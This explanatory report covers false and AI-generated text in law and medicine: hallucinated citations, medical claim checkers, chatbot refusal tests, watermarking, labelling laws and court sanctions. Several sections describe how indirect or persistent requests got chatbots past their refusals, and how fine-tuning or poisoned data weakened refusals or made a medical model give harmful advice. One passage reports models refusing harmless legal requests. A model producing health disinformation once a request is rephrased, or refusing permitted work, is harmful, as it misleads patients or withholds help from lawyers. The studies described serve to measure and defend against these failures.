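In *United States of America v. John C. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal in the Sixth Circuit, a lawyer's staff had used CoCounsel to prepare a brief. The decisions cited were real, but the court could not find some of the quotations in any relevant authority, according to the extract from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The brief also claimed that the court had reversed an increase in another defendant's sentence, when the court had upheld the increase. Checking only that the cases existed would have missed these errors. The lawyer should have caught them, and one case does not show how often CoCounsel makes such errors.

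Newer tests give a better idea of current accuracy but measure different things. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes how the testing company Vals AI compared products available in July 2025. Three legal research tools were 78 to 81 per cent accurate, ChatGPT with web search was 80 per cent accurate, and human lawyers were 69 per cent accurate. The comparison did not include Lexis or Westlaw, so it does not show whether their tools have improved since Magesh and colleagues tested them.

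LLRX also reports on a randomised trial with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal documents, produced about as many hallucinations as students who worked without AI. Those who used o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced more false material. Retrieval therefore seems to help, but work done with it was not necessarily free of errors, because students made mistakes without AI too.

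### Checking medical references and claims

Medical references are almost as easy to look up as court decisions. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents a free web tool that compares references with CrossRef and other scholarly indexes. Topaz and colleagues ran a similar check on a much larger scale when they audited biomedical papers.

Checking that a cited publication exists would not have stopped the journal article that cited a preprint about bixonimania, an invented disease, because the preprint had been posted on a real server. To catch the problem, an editor would have had to open the preprint, or at least recognise that the disease was fictitious.

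In their work on data poisoning, Alber and colleagues went further and checked the medical content of LLM answers. Their software extracts relations from an answer, such as a link between a drug and a disease, and looks for them in a knowledge graph of accepted relations. It should find a match for the statement that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. A claim that an ordinary blood pressure drug treats diabetes, like the one Han and colleagues' altered model produced, should have no match and be flagged.

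Alber and colleagues reported that this screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 of 0.857 and a recall of 0.919 imply a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. That share would be higher wherever harmful answers are rarer than in the test.

A list of accepted relations also leaves out much of what makes medical advice right or wrong. Aspirin reduces fever, but doctors generally avoid giving it to children because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous condition. A simple link between aspirin and fever includes neither the patient's age nor the dose. The graph also needs updating, because a new treatment may look false until somebody adds it, and a withdrawn one may still look acceptable.

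Even extracting the claim can be difficult. Artsi and colleagues note that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but can mean "right eye" in North America. Laboratories report HbA1c, a blood test used in diabetes, as a percentage in the United States and in different units in Britain. A checker that misread either would compare the wrong claim with its database.

For narrow questions, a specialised database can be much better than a general LLM. Artsi and colleagues describe a study that looked for dangerous drug combinations in real patients' medication lists. The standard method, which used established drug databases, found 280 clinically relevant interactions, while GPT-4 found 80. For combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm, the standard method found 85 and GPT-4 found 8, or 19 when the researchers asked about them specifically. GPT-4 is an old model, but there is little reason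 to replace a maintained drug database with an LLM that relies on its training data.

Somebody has to check claims about an individual patient against that patient's record, because a medical textbook or knowledge graph can't show whether they are true. In another study that Artsi and colleagues discuss, GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits, and 42 per cent of them contained hallucinations. Some mentioned follow-up appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged.

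An LLM can help with that comparison if it has the record. Elaraby and Maheswari (2025), in *SynClaimEval*, trained models to check whether a long document supports a claim. Their synthetic training data consisted of supported, unsupported and contradictory claims that GPT-4o wrote about documents, including biomedical papers. Human annotators agreed with at least 97 per cent of the sampled labels. The training improved the models' accuracy modestly and worked better when the false claims included contradictions as well as unsupported additions. But like the reviewer in the German pipeline, these models would approve a false statement that matched a forged record.

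Law and medicine therefore differ most at the start of the checking process. A court decision is the source of its own authority, so an official copy can settle whether it exists and what it says. A clinical statement gets its authority from evidence, and whether it is right can depend on the patient and on when it is made. The fields are more alike when it comes to interpreting a source, because lawyers also disagree about how broadly a precedent applies, and courts overrule earlier decisions.

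### Who bears the cost

An LLM can write a page of citations in seconds, but somebody has to check each one. If the person filing the document doesn't, the work falls to court clerks, judges and the other side's lawyers. Black describes a New York case, Landberg v. City of New York, in which an appeal judge criticised a lawyer for failing to report the opponent's false citations. Clients may therefore have to pay their own lawyers to check citations that the other side should have checked.

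Better models may not reduce this work. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent of the citations from early models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent in the best version from 2024, but rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. Newer models also included more citations in each document and often cited less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. Because the true citations need checking too, a reader has more to look up even when the error rate is lower.

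Automation reduces the work of checking but does not eliminate it. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps to check an excerpt, although a typical excerpt had only two case citations. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5 per cent of excerpts. The longest brief they collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. A person also has to investigate the software's false alarms.

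People without a lawyer have the hardest time checking legal citations. American court decisions are in the public domain, but the official federal system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per search. Free databases have gaps, especially in page numbers, so they are most useful for checking whether a case exists. In Canada, the non-profit CanLII gives free access to judgments from all courts, and its coverage is generally complete since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues argue that similar access in the United States would help both people and automated checkers.

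In medicine, an editor can easily look up references, but access to journals would not help an insurer check a suspicious discharge summary. The insurer has to ask the hospital, where someone has to find the record and confirm that they are allowed to share it. A patient who reads false advice online can ask a doctor or pharmacist, but only if the advice seems doubtful enough to ask about.

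## What can the makers of models and datasets do?

Companies that run chatbots can train them to refuse requests for false content, and two leading chatbots refused every such request in a recent test involving health myths. People who publish synthetic data can label it, record how they made it and limit who receives it. Developers can also watermark generated text. These measures mostly affect people who use a company's service or intend to follow the rules, not someone who runs an open model on their own computer. Refusals also do little to prevent accidental errors, such as a chatbot inventing precedents when a lawyer asks for real ones.

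### How often chatbots refuse

Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, tested six chatbots between 27 and 30 November 2025. They sent each one 90 requests for text supporting six false claims: that sunscreen causes cancer, that sugar causes cancer, that alkaline diets cure cancer, that vaccines are linked to autism, that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, and that genetically modified food is a means of population control.

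Thirty requests were direct, and the other 60 were indirect, presenting the same task in a different setting. Two researchers read every answer and counted it as disinformation if it presented the claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer. They agreed on every answer.

| Chatbot and model | Direct requests answered with disinformation (of 30) | Indirect requests (of 60) | All requests (%) |
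|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 | 60 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 | 64 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 | 67 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 | 73 |

Gemini refused every direct request but complied with 93 per cent of requests in one indirect style and 100 per cent in the other. It would have ranked equal to Claude and ChatGPT in a test with only direct requests. Modi and colleagues conclude that its safeguards responded mainly to how a request was phrased rather than what it asked for. But indirect requests were not always more effective. Grok complied with 63 per cent of direct requests but only 33 per cent in one indirect style.

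Copilot and ChatGPT both used OpenAI models, yet Copilot produced disinformation 60 times and ChatGPT never did. The models were different versions, so the test can't show how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the filters and instructions each company adds.

The perfect scores are encouraging, but 90 requests are not many. Even if they were a random sample of such requests, a chatbot that complied about 3 per cent of the time would have a one in 20 chance of passing all of them. The six claims are also famous myths that a model can easily identify as false.

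### Changes since 2023

The test repeated one from 2023, which Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) reported in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*. Claude 2 refused every request then, while ChatGPT, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and Llama 2 produced health disinformation when asked directly. ChatGPT and Gemini had therefore become better at refusing direct requests by 2025.

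Copilot seems to have got worse. It refused all direct requests at first in the 2023 study but, according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, no longer did so 12 weeks later. In 2025 it complied with almost half of them. A company can change its safeguards at any time without telling users, so a refusal rate applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test. Several of the companies have also released newer models since November 2025.

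### DeepSeek and invented references

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, found much weaker resistance. They published the study in November 2026 but tested the models in February and March 2025. They asked seven versions of DeepSeek and OpenAI models for statements supporting misleading medical claims, with two journal references each. If a model declined, they tried up to three more times with indirect requests.

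The models complied with 36 per cent of the 350 tasks when first asked directly and with another 50 per cent after indirect requests. They refused every request for the remaining 14 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 eventually complied with all 50 of its tasks and DeepSeek-R1 with 49. The most resistant model, a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot, complied with 35.

The DeepSeek models did better than the GPT-4o version in Copilot on direct requests alone, complying with 28 and 24 per cent of them, compared with 38 per cent. Their poor overall results came from the indirect requests. The totals look worse than those of Modi and colleagues partly because a model failed a task if it complied on any one of four attempts.

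Some of the failures were not serious. The 50 tasks covered only 14 claims, one for each medical specialty, and some of these were not clearly true or false. For example, a model that argues that drinking coffee is bad for the heart, which was one of the claims, has not necessarily produced disinformation.

Yang and colleagues checked all 600 references and found that 56 per cent cited articles that do not exist and another 8.5 per cent cited real articles that did not support the claim. A reader who looked up the references would have had a good chance of noticing a problem, even though the chatbot had complied.

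### Requests that look harmless

Both studies concern false claims about health, which a model can compare with what it learned in training, but a request for a forged record may not contain any. Someone who wants to defraud an insurer might ask for a discharge summary after a knee operation, and the NHS England team that made synthetic notes asked an LLM for much the same thing. The requests differ in how the person plans to use the text, which the model cannot detect. A company that refused all such requests would also block researchers, teachers and software testers.

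Longer conversations are another weakness. Modi and colleagues started a new conversation for each request, so they did not test what happens when a user persists. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test in which researchers asked LLMs to help with academic fraud. When the researchers kept the conversation going with simple replies, every model eventually agreed to help with at least some of the requests, though sometimes only by giving information that would help users commit the fraud themselves.

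There seems to be no comparable test for law, such as one that asks chatbots for an invented precedent or a misleading account of tenants' rights. The nearest study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), looks at the opposite problem, refusing harmless requests. It tested four small open models of the kind that a court or law firm might run on its own computers. The models refused significantly more often when a harmless request began with a claim of authority that they couldn't verify. The effect was much weaker in German than in French.

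Companies that want to make exceptions for professionals face a problem. A model has some reason to ignore a user's claim to be a lawyer, because anyone can make that claim. But in this test, honest lawyers who explained why they were asking got less help than if they had said nothing.

### Why refusals do not cover open models

A chatbot company can block requests mainly by training the model to refuse and by running separate software that screens requests and answers. Someone who downloads an open model gets only the refusal training, because the screening software stays on the company's servers.

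Fine-tuning can also undo some of a model's safety training. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1 on ordinary questions with answers from people or from LLMs. They then asked the models harmful questions, and another LLM graded each answer for harmfulness and quality. Both kinds of training data could weaken refusals, but the models trained on human answers tended to give poorer responses, while those trained on synthetic answers kept their quality. Fine-tuning on synthetic data may therefore make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and its answers may be more useful than those of a model fine-tuned on human answers.

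The size of the effect is uncertain. On the hardest questions, about 39 per cent of the smaller model's answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for both harmfulness and quality, but that figure combines all versions of the model, including the original. The grader was itself a Llama model, and no person checked a sample of its grades.

Although Schaffelder and Gatt did not use medical or legal training data, their results are a warning to developers like Bashir and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on synthetic questions about German law. A hospital or law firm that fine-tunes a model this way could accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Accuracy tests would not reveal this, so developers should repeat refusal tests after fine-tuning.

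Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful advice in answer to ordinary questions. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a test of GPT-4o on about 200 hospital notes. After training on deliberately bad medical answers, the model recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for 20 per cent of the patients, compared with 99.5 per cent after training on normal answers. It recommended a dangerous drug combination for 60 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent. Its scores on standard medical questions barely changed.

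The researchers trained GPT-4o through a commercial service, so the provider received the harmful examples and could in principle have screened them. No provider can do this when someone fine-tunes an open model at home.

The same researchers tried several ways to detect or reduce the damage. Training on poisoned data produced larger values in the parameters added by fine-tuning, but an inspector would need a clean version of the model for comparison. Rewording questions before they reached the model reduced the attack's success by an average of 43 per cent for GPT-4o and 17 per cent for Llama 3.3, but an attacker who expected this defence could cancel most of its effect. The researchers advise using fine-tuned models only from trusted sources. This protects a hospital from a dishonest supplier, but it does not protect the public from someone who fine-tunes a model to deceive.

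### Labels and records of origin

Makers of datasets can reduce the accidental spread of false text by labeling it clearly. Apartsin and Aperstein want the label to stay with the text wherever it circulates. This requires a label in every record, because someone may copy a single note without the dataset's web page. Developers may need to remove the label from the text before training, since a model could learn to write it, but they can keep it in a separate field.

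No experiment seems to have measured how many mistakes labels prevent. The best evidence comes from *Paediatrics & Child Health*, which published cases of imaginary patients without labelling them as imaginary, and this affected many later studies.

Labelling text as synthetic is not enough for users to judge how reliable it is. They also need to know which source and model the developer used, how the developer filtered the results and whether an expert read them. Apartsin and Aperstein report that few studies describe the model, instructions, settings and filters in enough detail for others to repeat the work. It is also unsettled what checks a synthetic dataset must pass before a model trained on it can be used in patient care, and who should certify them.

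Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024), at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, make similar recommendations in *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, though they were writing about software that detects harmful content online, not medicine or law. They worry most about developers repeatedly using synthetic data to make more synthetic data, which drifts further from the original each time. A record of the data's origin lets later users see how many times this has happened, but such records have tended to become incomplete or out of date, so somebody has to maintain them.

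Documentation could also help people catch forgeries. If a forger copied a note from a public synthetic dataset, an insurer could search the dataset and find the original. A published list of typical flaws, such as nursing entries that appear too often, could help the insurer recognise other notes from the same pipeline. But the forger could also read the list and correct the flaws, or delete the label that marks a note as synthetic.

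### What expert review can and cannot settle

Experts can find errors that automatic checks miss, as clinicians did for the NHS England pipeline. *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that makes expert review easier. It shows a reviewer a synthetic text next to the most similar real ones and lets them add comments without programming. The team demonstrated it on European court cases and American hospital notes.

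The reviewer needs to know the field, as one of their examples shows. Synthetic text sometimes repeats names from the real documents it was based on. A judge's name in a court decision may be harmless, but a patient's name in a hospital note is a breach of privacy, and a program that only counted repeated names would treat the two alike.

The software also automatically scores synthetic text for usefulness, privacy, fairness and resemblance to real text. None of these scores measures how easily someone could misuse the text. Greater resemblance normally indicates quality, but it would also make a note more useful to a forger. Ramesh and colleagues warn that good scores could create a false sense of security, and some synthetic text may be unethical to generate however well it scores.

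Expert review creates another problem when the examples are meant to be false. A doctor who reviews a set of fallacies can remove any that are mislabelled or actually true. The remaining fallacies might then be more convincing, as well as more accurate as training data.

### Should researchers publish false examples?

Johansson and colleagues recommend sharing synthetic data on harmful content only with trusted parties who have a legitimate need for it. They mention Jihadology, a website that collected terrorist material for researchers and then faced accusations of helping to spread it. They also describe a researcher who trained a model on posts from 4chan, a barely moderated discussion site, and let it post there. The model produced about 15,000 posts in a day, reportedly as vile as the originals. A collection of harmful text can therefore be dangerous even if nobody reads it, because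 someone can use it to train a model that produces more.

Poliakov and Shvai published both the 901 synthetic fallacies from their MisSynth project and the code that made them, although they acknowledged the risk of misuse.

The release has benefits. Poliakov and Shvai fine-tuned five small models on the data, using a laptop, and all five classified fallacies better than GPT-4 had in an earlier study, with F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.72 against GPT-4's 0.65. Because the data and code are public, a university or fact-checking group without much money can repeat the work or find mistakes in it. But all the scores come from one benchmark, so they don't show that the models would recognise misleading health claims elsewhere.

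The risk seems fairly small in this case, because the fallacies are short and a deceiver could get false health claims from one of the chatbots that complied in the tests above. Withholding only the 901 examples would have achieved little, because anyone with the published code could generate more. To limit access, Poliakov and Shvai would have had to withhold the code too, which would have prevented other researchers from checking how the data was made.

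The balance would be different for thousands of complete, realistic patient files, or for false treatment advice that doctors had made as plausible as possible. Such a collection would save a deceiver more work and be harder to reproduce with a chatbot. Its makers could publish their results and a small sample, and give the full set only to researchers who explained why they needed it.

Restricted release is hard to enforce. Meta's first Llama model leaked through 4chan in 2023, after which Meta had no real control over who used it. A text dataset is much smaller than a model and easier to copy. No study seems to have compared how often people misuse open and restricted datasets, so the case for restriction rests on individual examples. There also seems to be no public example of a medical or legal dataset that its makers withheld because of the risk of misuse.

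### How a text watermark works

A watermark makes generated text recognisable without changing what a reader notices. In one common design, the software that runs the model adds it in four steps:

1. Before each new token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into two halves, usually called green and red. The division looks random and changes from token to token.
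2. It slightly raises the probability of every green token.
3. The model's next token is then drawn using the adjusted probabilities. If "healing well" and "healing nicely" were equally likely and only "nicely" is green, the text will more often say "nicely".
4. Later, a detector with the same key works out which tokens were green and counts them.

In ordinary writing, about half the tokens will be green by chance. For a text with T tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates

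z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose a 200-token note has 140 green tokens. Chance would give about 100, so z is 40 divided by 7.07, or 5.7. Text without the watermark would score that high roughly once in 100 million tries. An ordinary statistical detector, which has no key, cannot offer such a low false positive rate.

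A watermark that favors certain words needs some freedom in the choice of words. After "The patient was discharged home in stable", the next word will almost certainly be "condition", whether or not the watermark favors it. Quotations from a statute leave no freedom. Medical and legal documents contain many fixed phrases, so they probably carry a weaker watermark than an essay of the same length.

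### What survives rewording and retraining

Rewording replaces many of the tokens, and the new ones are green only half the time. If 30 per cent of the 200-token note keeps its original pattern, the expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to 112, and z falls to 1.7. About one human text in 20 would score that high, so the score doesn't prove that a model wrote the note.

Length can make up for some of the loss. A 2,000-token document reworded the same way would have about 1,120 green tokens and a z of 5.4, which is still strong evidence. A watermark could therefore remain detectable in a long report or a large synthetic dataset but not in a single nursing entry. Heavier rewording, or translation into another language and back, would leave less of the pattern.

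A watermark can also leave traces in a model trained on the watermarked text, because the model picks up some of the text's slight bias towards green tokens. In 2024 researchers at Meta reported that they could detect these traces in an open model with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of its fine-tuning text had the watermark. This could help a company find out whether someone had trained a model on its chatbot's answers, but not whether those answers were true.

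The software that selects a model's tokens adds this kind of watermark, so anyone who runs an open model can use software that doesn't. Researchers have tried to train models to produce the pattern themselves, but further fine-tuning can weaken it, as it does with refusals.

### Who uses text watermarks

Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that it was using a text watermark called SynthID in Gemini. It had tested the watermark on nearly 20 million answers and found no loss of quality that users noticed, and it released the code for other developers. OpenAI said the same year that it had built an accurate text watermark but had not released it, partly because people could easily remove the watermark by having another model reword the text. It also worried about the effect on people who use AI to write in a second language.

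Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI text carries a watermark in 2026. Testing a document for one requires the AI company's key or a detector it provides, and companies don't have to share their keys. Legal duties to mark AI-generated content may make watermarking more common among large providers.

Wider use of watermarks would help most with text that nobody has tried to disguise, such as synthetic notes that have lost their labels. A developer collecting training data could filter these out automatically. Watermarks would help an insurer less, because a doctor's honest letter and a forged one would carry the same watermark if both came from the same chatbot. A missing watermark would not show that a document is genuine either, since a forger can choose a model that doesn't add one.

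## What do laws, courts and professional bodies require?

The European Union and China require AI providers to mark the text their systems generate, while California's main labelling law covers only images, video and audio. Courts hold whoever files a document responsible for its citations, whether or not AI wrote them. People who set out to deceive mostly face older laws on fraud, forgery and interference with justice, which apply regardless of the tool used. Those laws usually require proof of what the person knew, which can be hard to obtain.

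### What AI providers must mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on sale until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirmed that day that the grace period had ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. A company that ignores it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

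The duty to mark text applies whether or not the text is true. The Act exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, so a letter that a doctor wrote and software just corrected may carry no mark.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and the developer of Grok, which are among the providers whose models often complied with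 requests for false health claims, are not on the published list.

Signatories to the code must also give the public a free way to check whether content came from their systems, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. This may be less useful for text than it seems. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ explains that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods and allows only specialists to use it. The restriction is a sensible precaution against false accusations, but it could leave an insurance clerk with no tool to test a suspicious letter.

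Since 1 September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) have required visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, the information stored alongside its content. The visible label must remain when a user downloads, copies or exports the content. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the chatbot of one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, adds a disclaimer to copied text. The rules forbid tampering with labels, but a user can still delete the disclaimer and paste the rest into a new document without the metadata.

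The Chinese measures also let a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. That record could be more useful to an investigator than the label, because it may show who requested a forged document.

The California AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out that the Act does not apply to text. An AI video of a doctor would need a mark in California, but a false discharge summary or court judgment would not. In August the legislature was considering SB 1000, which would remove the user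 threshold.

The two Western systems are otherwise similar. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the European working group on marking, who credit California's law with helping them negotiate their own rules.

The EU's marking duty also covers systems released under open-source licences, though users can still remove the marking software. From January 2027, California will bar websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. The California law excludes text, so this ban will not affect models that generate only text.

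### What publishers and platforms must disclose

The AI Act separately requires deployers (people and organisations that use AI systems professionally) to visibly label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. In guidelines adopted on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) includes public health and the administration of justice among these matters. One of its examples is a lifestyle website's AI-altered article comparing the effects of diets on a disease.

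No label is necessary if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include checking the facts, not just correcting the spelling. A health publisher that employs a competent editor can therefore use AI without a label. However, a dishonest publisher could falsely claim that its text had been reviewed, and an authority would have to investigate to prove otherwise.

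Most of the documents that worry insurers and courts fall outside this labelling duty because nobody publishes them. The Commission excludes private professional correspondence, internal documents, a consultant's advice to a client and a chatbot's answer to a single user. A discharge summary sent to an insurer looks much more like private correspondence than a publication. The text may still need the provider's hidden mark, but this rule doesn't require the sender to add a visible label.

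The Act applies more easily to the AI-generated "doctors" who sell supplements. It requires deployers to label deepfakes, which are realistic AI images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. It relaxes this rule for satire and fiction, but the Commission says a teleshopping-style video with simulated people selling a product doesn't qualify.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce serious risks on their services. One measure it suggests is prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not AI made them. The measure doesn't mention text.

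China places more of the work of labelling on users and platforms. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, according to the American law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). Platforms look for hidden labels and signs of AI generation, and can mark a post as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. An inaccurate detector could lead a platform to publicly mark an honest doctor's article as suspected AI content.

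Chinese authorities also enforce their rules on a large scale. By early September 2026, a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These figures also cover violent and vulgar material, impersonation and content harmful to children. They don't show how many items contained false medical or legal claims, or whether labels prevented anyone from believing them.

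| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers generated text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provider's hidden mark | Since August 2026; older systems since December | Since September 2025 | Since August 2026, for images, video and audio |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and unreviewed text on public matters | AI content generally | The provider must offer the option |
| Platforms | The largest must reduce serious risks | Must check for and label AI content | Must display hidden information from 2027 |
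| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Depends on other laws | $5,000 per violation per day |

### What lawyers and litigants must verify

A lawyer's duty to check citations is older than generative AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The American Bar Association applied existing professional duties to AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but the lawyer remains responsible for the result.

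Some courts have added a more explicit requirement. In late May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida amended the state's court rules so that filers must verify in their filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. This makes it harder for filers to claim they did not know they had to check. A false statement would also be some evidence of dishonesty, although people can sign a routine form without reading it.

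The wording clearly covers an invented case or a wrong volume number, but less clearly covers a real case that doesn't support the argument. Older duties fill that gap by forbidding lawyers to knowingly misstate the law to a court. The new rule is therefore most useful against invented cases and wrong volume numbers, which are the errors software already detects best.

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the Fifth Circuit, considered a similar rule in 2023 and decided not to adopt it. It punished false citations without one in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). A lawyer had used AI to draft much of a reply brief, and the court ordered her to pay $2,500 after finding 21 invented quotations or serious misstatements in it. She answered the court's questions evasively, and the judges indicated that her penalty would probably have been lighter if she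 had been more candid. They also refused to accept ignorance of AI's risks as an excuse.

The English High Court set out a wider range of penalties in June 2025, when it considered two cases together. In the first, *Ayinde v Haringey*, a barrister had cited several nonexistent decisions in a homelessness dispute and denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either cited false cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Either would have justified proceedings for contempt of court, the offence of interfering with or defying a court. The judges chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was inexperienced and poorly supervised, but referred her to her regulator.

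Wood writes in *Should lawyers stop using generative AI to prepare their legal arguments?* that the court cut the claimant's recoverable costs from £20,000 to £6,500.

In the second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had used AI for the research, and his solicitor had relied on his findings. The court held that this reversed their proper roles, since the client was entitled to rely on the solicitor's research. It listed the steps a judge could take, from a public reprimand or an order for costs to contempt proceedings and a referral to the police.

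People without a lawyer have similar duties in England. Wood describes a trade mark appeal in which Mustapha Soufian, representing himself, submitted false cases after using ChatGPT. According to the ruling, "an unrepresented person is still under a duty not to mislead the court". Courts can consider inexperience when choosing a penalty, but the other side still has to spend time on the false cases.

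### How severe the sanctions are

Sanctions are usually heavier when a lawyer hides the problem. The penalty in Mata v. Avianca was $5,000, while the Oregon court that found a cover-up imposed more than $110,000. The Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern for his false citations was suspended for a year and a day, but had to serve only 90 days if he completed probation.

Sanctions can also depend on each lawyer's part in the filing. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility. Signing a filing can make a lawyer answerable for research done by someone else.

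Judges can also impose non-financial penalties. Amir (2026), in *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'*, reports that an American judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI. Removal may harm a lawyer more than a small fine would, but it also harms clients, who have to find and pay a new lawyer. Striking out a claim would harm clients even more. A court may therefore prefer to order the lawyer to pay personally.

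### Whether sanctions deter

The number of known cases rose steeply after Mata, despite the publicity. Far more people were using AI and far more courts were looking for its errors, so the rise doesn't prove that sanctions fail. If filings prepared with AI doubled and sanctions cut the share containing false citations by a third, the number of bad filings would still rise by a third.

The recent quarterly fall in Charlotin's counts doesn't prove that sanctions work either, since it has other possible explanations. To measure deterrence, researchers would need the number of filings prepared with AI and an error rate that didn't depend on judges noticing the errors. They could check random samples of filings from Florida and similar states before and after Florida's rule. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

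Penalties may have a limited effect. A penalty deters people who know they are taking a risk, and many filers believed the chatbot. Self-represented litigants, who account for most American cases, have no licence to lose and may never hear about a fine against a lawyer. Most American entries involving lawyers record no professional sanction. A few lawyers appear more than once, although some of their later filings may have predated the first reprimand.

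Sanctions could still change how law firms work. A partner who reads about *Fletcher* may require someone to open every cited case, which would prevent errors even if junior lawyers didn't fear a fine. In *Ayinde*, the High Court said that guidance alone was insufficient and asked heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps. For people without lawyers, a warning on the filing form and free access to judgments may help more than a larger penalty.

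### Rules for medicine

Medical regulators license people, so older rules don't easily cover a chatbot that calls itself a doctor. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 489, prohibits developers and deployers of AI systems from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely suggest a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use can count as a separate violation, and the state's professional boards can take action.

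AB 489 covers who a chatbot appears to be, and does not forbid wrong advice from one that makes clear it is software. Illinois went further for mental health in August 2025, when it banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both laws work best against a company with an address and a product to protect, and an anonymous account that posts videos of a fake doctor may have neither.

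According to CMS, a real doctor whose face appears in such a video may have claims in Britain for invasion of privacy, defamation and false endorsement, a form of the English claim called passing off. Defamation requires serious harm to the doctor's reputation, and passing off requires a reputation with commercial value, which a celebrity can show more easily than a hospital consultant. For any of these claims, the doctor also has to find the defendant. CMS adds that the platforms hosting the videos might be liable as well as the creators.

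Advertising law may offer a simpler way to act against AI-generated videos of doctors promoting food supplements. British rules prohibit health claims for supplements that refer to the recommendation of an individual doctor, even if the doctor is real and agreed to take part. A regulator that relied on this rule would not have to prove that AI made the video. It could ask the platform to remove the advertisement, though the seller might return under another name.

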